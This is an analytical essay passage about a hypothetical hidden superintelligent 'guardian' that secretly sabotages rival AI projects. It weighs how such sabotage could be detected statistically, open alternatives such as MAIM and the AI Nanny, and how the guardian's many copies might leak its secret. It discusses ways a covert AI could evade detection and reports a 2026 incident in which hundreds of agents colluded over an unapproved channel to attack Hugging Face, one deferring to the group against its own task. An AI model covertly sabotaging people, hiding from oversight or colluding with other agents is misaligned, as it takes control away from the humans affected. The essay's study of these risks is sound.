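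Finally, a guardian could reveal itself to a few builders and ask them to stop. This would make deterrence possible, and the builders would at least be given a reason and a chance to argue against it. But each of them could tell others. If 20 people knew the secret and each independently had a 2% chance of disclosing it each year, the chance of at least one disclosure within ten years would be about 98%. The guardian would again need everyone to comply, this time by keeping the secret, and it would have to tell more people whenever new builders appeared. Everyone else would be living under an arrangement that a small group was keeping from them.

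### What repeated failure would reveal

Covert disruption also leaves a statistical trace. Suppose 20% of projects fail by chance, and a guardian, if there is one, stops every project. If chance failures are independent, the probability that five projects in a row fail is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, without a guardian and 1 with one. Five failures in a row would therefore favour the guardian hypothesis by 3,125 to 1.

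If only the natural 20% of projects failed, the record would contain no evidence against the guardian, but the guardian would have to do nothing, and the other 80% would each produce a rival. The table shows what happens if the guardian stops some projects that would otherwise have succeeded, raising the overall failure rate to the figure in the first column.

| Overall failure rate | Chance that at least one of five projects succeeds | How strongly five failures favour the guardian |
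|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.97% | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 92% | 243 to 1 |
| 90% | 41% | 1,845 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.9% | 2,972 to 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 3,125 to 1 |

Letting an occasional project succeed would not help the guardian much. If each project had a 90% chance of failing, the guardian would have a 41% chance of facing at least one rival after five projects. If all five failed, the evidence against it would still be more than half as strong as if its policy were to stop every project.

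How easily a guardian could hide depends heavily on how often projects fail without its interference. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the results of AI training are hard to predict, so a disappointing one need not look suspicious. If 80% of projects failed by chance, five failures would favour sabotage over chance by only about 3 to 1. If engineers became so reliable that only 5% failed, the ratio would be 3.2 million to 1. A guardian could therefore hide more easily in the early years of a technology than after people had learned to make it work. It might also leave lesser AI projects alone and stop only those near the threshold of superintelligence, so that builders would have no record of how often such projects fail by chance.

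To get the odds that the guardian exists, one multiplies the ratio of 3,125 to 1 by the odds one would have given before the failures, so the ratio alone does not show that the guardian probably exists. If the earlier odds were one in a million, five failures would raise them to about 1 in 320, and it would take nine to make the guardian a more likely explanation than chance. A low prior probability therefore delays the discovery, in this case by only four more failures.

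Other explanations for the failures would hide the guardian better. Suppose that, before the failures, there was a 1% chance that some shared obstacle, such as a mistake in everyone's theory, would make every project fail. Such an obstacle would make the five failures just as likely as a guardian would. After them, the probability of a shared obstacle is about 97%, while the probability of a guardian is still only about 1 in 10,000, and further failures could not raise it above that. Builders would need a different kind of evidence, which they could get by testing the parts of a design separately or repeating a failed project under different conditions. If every part worked and only the finished system kept failing, a mistaken theory would become less plausible. The guardian would then have to interfere with the tests too, which would leave more evidence for investigators to find.

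A guardian that redirects teams early leaves fewer failures from which to infer its existence. If it diverted four of the five teams before they started, the one remaining failure would favour its existence by only 5 to 1. People might still wonder why so few teams had tried an obviously promising idea, but such ideas often go untried because they are unfashionable, underfunded or overlooked.

### Enforcing the rule in the open

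Preventing a second superintelligence does not require secrecy, and the best-known proposals for controlling dangerous technology would operate openly. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would keep dangerous technology under control while humans worked out how to create a much more powerful intelligence safely. The machine would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a large number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

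The AI Nanny would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. A hidden guardian could have the same inhibition, but it would have to guess what people would think, and nobody could correct it. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to consider suggestions from thoughtful humans that it had misinterpreted its goals, but it would be hard for them to make such suggestions if they did not know it existed.

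When asked how the Nanny would recognize a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This works only while the Nanny is far ahead of the people it supervises, and Goertzel would forbid it to increase its own intelligence rapidly. Humans with increasingly capable AI tools might therefore narrow the gap during the 200 years. He also admitted that setting up the Nanny would require either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party installing it without everyone else's permission.

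LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully superintelligent AI safe. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to make safe, because its designers would not have to ensure that its goals survived radical changes to itself. He may be right, but a machine that controls the world's robots could do enormous harm without rewriting itself.

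Goertzel returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, where he also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent vastly superhuman intelligence forever. Unlike a 200-year ban, which postpones the decision, a permanent ban would make it for every later generation.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at getting states to cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" run by humans, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send someone to investigate.

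Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was somewhat more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates but less than 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Either way, money would probably not be the main obstacle. Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

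He does suggest that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until a threat appeared, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. A guardian would always need to be this ready. It would also need to watch nearly everyone capable of building a rival, so secrecy would hide the surveillance from people without sparing them from it.

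Hendrycks and colleagues would leave enforcement to rival states, in a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, starting with covert interference and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. One proposed red line is a large fleet of AIs conducting AI research without human involvement. The scheme avoids the need to trust a single enforcer, but it requires each state to detect dangerous projects and judge them correctly.

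Critics doubt that governments could reliably detect a rival's dangerous AI project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres can mislead. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it needlessly, or overlook a new algorithm that needed much less hardware. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials. *Refining MAIM* adds that AI research may become automated so gradually that no single step clearly crosses the threshold for an attack. It favours restrictions at an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres.

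Others question whether the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a state. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that halted its own programme would lose about as much as one whose programme was sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but predicts that it would slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It also warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

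Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence itself and would exist without their proposal. They think that under most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond after AI research becomes fully automated. They also think an imprecise red line can deter, like the American threat to answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. In their view, deterrence would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence forever, as long as it gave states time to negotiate inspections and enforceable limits.

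Researchers associated with RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed alternatives that depend less on attacking rivals. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI systems and infrastructure resilient enough that states have less reason to fear another's early lead. Neither approach creates a permanent monopoly, so neither would satisfy a guardian that could not tolerate an equal.

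All of these open schemes could make the same mistakes as a hidden guardian, including sabotaging harmless projects. But under an open scheme, a government that lost a data centre to an attack could protest, produce evidence and demand inspections. The guardian's victims could not, because they would not know that anyone had attacked them. Open enforcement also reveals to determined builders what they have to evade, a disadvantage the guardian would have to accept if it wanted the benefits of warning people.

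### An exception to non-interference

A guardian could follow a non-interference rule, except that it would stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. This could still be called non-interference because it leaves people free to do almost everything else, including choosing their own governments, beliefs and ways of life. The exception may also reduce interference overall, since a rival superintelligence might steer humanity far more than the guardian did. Without the exception, the rule would last only until someone built a superintelligence that did not follow it.

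A reader commenting on Gilster's essay defended hidden intervention more broadly, arguing that even friendly contact can harm a society because some people will exploit whatever advantage it gives them. The reader added that subtle interventions might be the best way to keep a culture from destroying itself.

Cambias, by contrast, objects to hands-off policies in general. He considers it arrogant to watch a society secretly while ignoring what its members want, and thinks it would be more respectful to introduce oneself and leave if asked. His objection applies more strongly to a guardian, because it overrules its wards as well as watching them. Unlike India's ban on visiting North Sentinel Island, the guardian's exception restricts the protected people themselves, and what it forbids could be their most important invention. They might have used a second superintelligence to cure diseases,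 settle other planets or discover that they already had a guardian.

The guardian would also have a conflict of interest. Stopping a rival might protect humanity from a dangerous machine, but it would always protect the guardian's own position too, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason had led it to act. Builders would never have heard of the guardian's rule, so they couldn't deliberately obey it or know they were breaking it.

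Stopping people from building something is interference in the ordinary sense of the word. The size of this exception to non-interference depends largely on how many people could build a superintelligence. If only a few companies could afford to, a guardian might leave nearly everyone else alone. If it became cheap enough for small groups to try, the guardian would have to monitor laboratories, universities and perhaps private computers, and the exception would cover much of ordinary scientific life. Goertzel's 200-year limit would at least keep that from continuing indefinitely. A hidden guardian could set itself the same deadline, but no one would know when it had passed.

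## Failures inside the guardian

Even a guardian that had stopped every rival builder would depend on its many parts to keep its secret. To watch every laboratory that might build a second superintelligence, it would have to run copies of itself, or smaller programs that work for it, on many computers. It would keep spare copies in different places in case of a fire or power cut. Some parts would specialize, for instance in reading scientific papers or intercepting messages. Hardware also wears out while human technology improves, so to last, the guardian would eventually have to build successors.

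### When many parts count as one agent

For Bostrom, shared values can make many parties one agency, so a thousand copies with the same goal would be one agent even if they never communicated. The compliance argument requires the stricter test that applied to blocs of civilizations. Under that test, the parts form one agent only if none of them can break the rule while the others want to keep it.

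A guardian could pass this test for some acts and fail it for others. If a cyberattack requires keys from several parts, no part can launch one alone, but any single part with access to an email account or a printer could still tell humans about the guardian. For the same guardian, the number n in the compliance formula would then be 1 for attacks and perhaps many thousands for disclosures.

### Acting and disclosing

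Take a guardian made of five copies, each with a 1% chance of going wrong during some period, independently of the others. An action goes ahead only if at least three copies vote for it. The chance that three or more go wrong and approve something they should not is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. But a copy that goes wrong by telling humans about the guardian needs no votes. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which is about 5,000 times as high.

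| Copies | Votes needed | Chance of an unauthorized action | Chance of a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 3,400 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 in 2.9 million | 6.8% |
| 101 | 51 | practically zero | 64% |

Adding copies makes the guardian's actions more reliable but its secret less safe. A disclosure is also harder to reverse than other unauthorized actions, which the remaining copies may be able to stop if they notice them early. Once humans know the secret, the other copies cannot undo the disclosure by outvoting the copy that made it.

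The guardian could try to require its copies to vote before disclosing anything. The five copies might be able to reach the outside world only through a gate that opens when three of them agree. If the gate stopped 99% of lone attempts, the chance that any copy disclosed something would fall from 4.9% to 0.05%. But a guardian works by changing things in the world, and a copy that can quietly alter a file can also leave a message in it, so the gate would have to check every alteration for hidden messages.

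Cryptographers can split a password into five fragments so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. This would protect the guardian's passwords but would not keep its existence secret, because humans would have enough evidence if a single part of the guardian showed them how it worked.

### Why copies fail together

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is right only if the copies fail independently, and copies of the same program are unlikely to. If a design error makes one copy misjudge a situation, it will probably make the others misjudge it too, and then a vote won't correct the mistake. In the next table, each copy's risk is still about 1%, but some of that risk comes from a fault that all five share.

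| Part of the risk that comes from a shared fault | Chance of an unauthorized action | Chance of a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| One hundredth | 1 in 9,100 | 4.9% |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 3.0% |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1% |

Even if only 1% of the risk is shared, an unauthorized action becomes about eleven times as likely. If all of it is shared, voting does not reduce the risk. Shared faults make disclosure less likely, because copies that always fail together have only one chance to fail, but never less likely than with a single copy.

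The guardian could give its parts different designs to make its votes more useful. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. But diversity would move the guardian towards the top row of the table, where unauthorized actions are rarest and disclosures are most common.

### Parts with goals of their own

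The parts may also have different goals. "Protect humanity" is too vague an instruction for a program that sorts telescope images, so the guardian would probably give it a narrower target. A program rewarded for finding rival builders might report harmless ones, or even encourage some. A part responsible for preventing epidemics might conclude that it could save more lives by telling doctors what it knew. If it told them, it would be defecting out of kindness, like the civilizations that break the zoo's rule.

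*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, examined how agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated through a message board nobody had approved, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

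Many of the agents cooperated closely. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some accepted their own failure for the benefit of the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay, and was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Nobody had designed this group, and it pursued an aim OpenAI had not chosen. A guardian would be in roughly the same position towards its own parts as OpenAI was towards these agents, so it could not assume that parts that cooperate well with each other would also do what it wants.

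The agents also did not all behave alike, and hundreds did not join the attack. Copies of a model start with the same weights, but they receive different messages and choose their words partly at random, so they can reach different decisions. The numbers are only a rough measure of how far copies diverge, because more than one model took part and some agents may never have had the chance to join.

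The evidence about disclosure points the other way. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer, says that three agents considered warning humans, but that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,206 agents in its data tried. If the agents had been independent, this would be compatible with a disclosure rate of up to about 1 in 400. At that rate, a guardian with 1,000 parts would have a 92% chance of at least one disclosure on a similar occasion. But the agents were influencing each other, so their silence may have been due more to that influence than to how likely each agent was to disclose on its own.

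Humans learned a lot about the incident anyway, from records of the agents' messages and reasoning. But the investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones reports that they did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. A guardian that used copies of itself to inspect other copies would have the same problem, and it might have no outsider to ask for a second opinion.

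The incident shows that separate AI agents can find ways to communicate and act together against their operator's wishes, and that some may not take part. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would have this problem with its own parts. The agents were far less capable than a guardian would be, faced tests that were sometimes impossible to pass, and were not built to keep a secret for centuries. A superintelligence might understand its parts much better than OpenAI understood its agents, but those parts might also be superintelligent and therefore better at evading supervision.

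### Whether a machine can keep the same goals

Even if the guardian's parts all want the same thing at first, it has to keep them that way through copying, repair and replacement. People disagree about how hard this would be. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* discusses the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. The blog had used this idea in a larger argument for the importance of the present century, but the post calls it one of the argument's weakest points and describes the blog's treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

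Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later made a more detailed case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally. Error correction could keep them exact, and copies in many places could survive the destruction of any one site. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would interrupt it.

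An example with invented numbers shows how powerful error correction is. Suppose the guardian's goals fill one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day. The guardian stores several copies of the file, compares them daily and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, it would take about six weeks on average for some bit to be wrong in a majority of them. With seven, the chance of that happening even once in a million years would be only about 1 in 10,000, as long as the errors were independent. Human institutions have nothing comparable, since each generation has to teach its values to the next.

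The method works best if a machine's goals are stored in their own file, separate from the rest of its thinking. But in today's models, whatever goals they have are spread through billions of weights along with everything else they have learned. A guardian with the same structure could keep a complete copy of its original self and restart from it whenever it suspected that something had changed. However, restarting would erase whatever it had learned since the copy was made, including what rival builders had been doing.

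Redesigning the guardian is a harder problem than copying it, because an improved successor must differ from its predecessor, and comparing the two bit by bit cannot show whether they will pursue the same goals. If each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving the guardian's commitment to non-interference, the commitment would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. A guardian could avoid this risk by never improving itself, but its abilities would then stay fixed, making it easier for rival builders to surpass them.

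A rule can change meaning when circumstances change, even if its wording stays the same. The United States Constitution has prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but courts have changed their minds about which punishments those are. A guardian that had promised never to reveal itself to humans might have to decide whether the promise covered people with computers in their brains, or machines that humans had raised as children. Copies of the guardian that had agreed about every earlier case might disagree about this one. They could consult a stored early copy, but they would first have to explain the new situation to it, and how they explained it might determine its answer.

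Copies that work separately may also drift apart because they have different experiences. If their differences accumulate at random, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of time. Copies that reconciled their views every day would therefore drift only about a nineteenth as far between reconciliations as copies that did so once a year. A guardian on Earth could do this continually. Parts scattered across the Galaxy would wait tens of thousands of years for a message, and then might be unable to tell whether the sender had drifted or had learned something important.

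Frequent contact can also spread bad arguments through the same connections that carry corrections. The OpenAI agent that hesitated and then went along with the group might have drifted less if it had stayed isolated. Random drift is probably easier to correct than drift shared by every copy. If every copy learned the same misleading lesson from the world, they would all drift in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

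Error correction would keep random damage to a guardian's memory manageable, but Finnveden and his co-authors make an exception for intelligent action. Most threats to a guardian involve intelligence, including rival builders, dissenting parts of the guardian and its redesigns of itself, so error correction does not protect against them.

### How long people keep secrets

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret concerns human beings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to stay silent. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

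L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The expression in square brackets is the compliance formula again, applied to the chance that at least one person talks in a given year. He estimated p from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
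| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee experiment, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, for a secret to have a 95% chance of lasting ten years, no more than 1,257 people can know it. The limit is 125 people for a century, and the same formula gives one person for ten thousand years.

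The formula underestimates the risk of exposure for very large groups. It uses the chance of a leak in one year as the average number of leaks per year, which therefore can't exceed one, however many people know. By this formula, every group takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks instead, which raised the limit to one leak a week. For a supposed plot by 886,640 drug company employees, he found a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks, whereas the yearly version would have given about 160. The simpler expression 1 − e^(−Npt) has no limit on the number of leaks and gives about 43 weeks, so it is a better guide for a guardian with a huge number of parts.

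Grimes's *Correction* (2016) dealt with a different mistake. When he applied the original formula to conspirators who gradually die, the chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell, which is impossible. He corrected the equation for groups of changing size and kept his conclusions, which concerned groups of constant size. A reader objected on the website of PLOS ONE, which published the study, that if such a serious error made no difference, the study had not tested the model on a wide enough range of cases.

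The estimates of p and N are more doubtful than the algebra. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the ones that did not. If only one in ten programmes like PRISM came to light within six years, the leak rate would be about a seventh of the estimate. He also objects to treating whole institutions as conspirators. The moon-landing calculation assumes that all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have known about a hoax, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. With 300 people, the original leak rate gives only a 6% chance of exposure in fifty years.

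But counting too many people also makes the leak rate look too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, the rate per person would have been a hundred times higher. The two errors might partly cancel out, but nobody has the figures to check.

The philosopher M Dentith, whose criticism Hagen develops, notes that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, took no part in the misconduct he revealed at the FBI's laboratory. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals. Hagen concedes that those who exposed the secrets were at least insiders. Being an insider is enough for a leak in the guardian's case, because a part that refuses to join in a deception can expose it just as well as one that has joined.

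Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that such arguments cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A guardian would be unlikely to fit that description, because it would keep adding copies and successors as long as it existed.

### Whether machines would leak as often

A guardian's parts might keep secrets much better than people do. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. The motives Ross mentions for leaving include moral outrage, a book deal and a lighter sentence. A book deal would be of little use to a copy of a superintelligence, and a copy that shared the guardian's goals would have nothing to gain by defeating them. The guardian could also test a copy in a great many simulated situations before trusting it with the secret.

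The copies would need to be far more discreet than people, because there could be so many of them. If a million copies each leaked at the lowest human rate that Grimes found, the secret would probably come out within about two months. Each copy would have to be about 80,000 times as reliable as those humans for the secret to have a 95% chance of lasting a thousand years. Copies that think much faster than people might also decide whether to talk as many times in a year as a person does in a lifetime.

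However, multiplying by the number of copies may be the wrong method. A million identical copies in identical circumstances would all keep the secret or all reveal it, so they would count as one. In practice their circumstances would differ, and one copy might meet the rare situation in which any of them would have talked. Software developers often discover a rare fault in a similar way, only after a million people have started using a program and one of them does the unusual thing that triggers it. The risk would depend on how many different situations the copies encountered, and figures about human whistleblowers don't measure that.

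The guardian could reduce the number of its parts that have access to the secret. Dentith notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realizing it. Similarly, a program could delete certain telescope images as instrument errors without having access to the real reason, so it could not reveal that reason. But a part without access to the secret also cannot take precautions to protect it. The program might keep a list of the images it deleted, and an astronomer who read the list might discover that something was being hidden.

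### Traces that nobody meant to leave

Such a list would be a leak even if nobody defected, and so would the technological debris that Crawford thinks might drift through even a careful quarantine. His argument builds on a suggestion Arkhipov made in the 1990s, and it applies even to societies that never leave their own planetary systems. Humans have already made a great deal of debris in about 70 years, and a society that mined asteroids would make far more. Abandoned giant structures would slowly grind down into dust, and the gravity of large planets can throw whole dead spacecraft into interstellar space.

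The societies that shed this debris would not have broken any rule, and might have died out before the zoo existed. The zoo could therefore be discovered even if every civilization complied.

Debris would be a weaker breach than a message, and the smallest specks would be very hard to find. But the keepers could not practically collect them all, or know how carefully humans would one day search the Moon.

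Crawford thinks keepers would struggle to hide the living planets on which technological species evolve. If astronomers found many rich biospheres but no technology, they might suspect concealment. They might equally conclude that life rarely develops technology, just as engineers might blame a run of failed AI projects on a mistaken theory.

A guardian on Earth would leave traces much closer to the people looking for them. It would need electricity, which its computers would turn into heat. If it used a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, someone would have to pay for the power. It could instead take a little computing time from each of millions of machines, but people notice small discrepancies. In 1986 the astronomer Clifford Stoll investigated a 75-cent error in the computer accounts of a California laboratory and uncovered a hacker who was selling military information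 to the KGB.

A guardian clever enough to falsify the accounts might avoid that mistake. It would have more trouble with evidence that people cannot yet read. Criminals in the 1970s had no reason to worry about leaving DNA, but police laboratories later identified some of them from stored samples. The guardian would have to anticipate every instrument humans might invent, or influence which ones they invented, and that influence would itself be a considerable interference.

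Traces also accumulate, so the risk grows faster than in Grimes's model, where the chance of exposure is the same every year. Suppose a guardian leaves ten lasting traces a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leading someone to the truth. After T years, the expected number of discoveries is 10 × 10⁻⁶ × T²/2. The chance of at least one discovery is 4.9% after a century but more than 99% after a thousand years. The guardian could remove old traces, but each removal would be another intervention and might leave a trace of its own.
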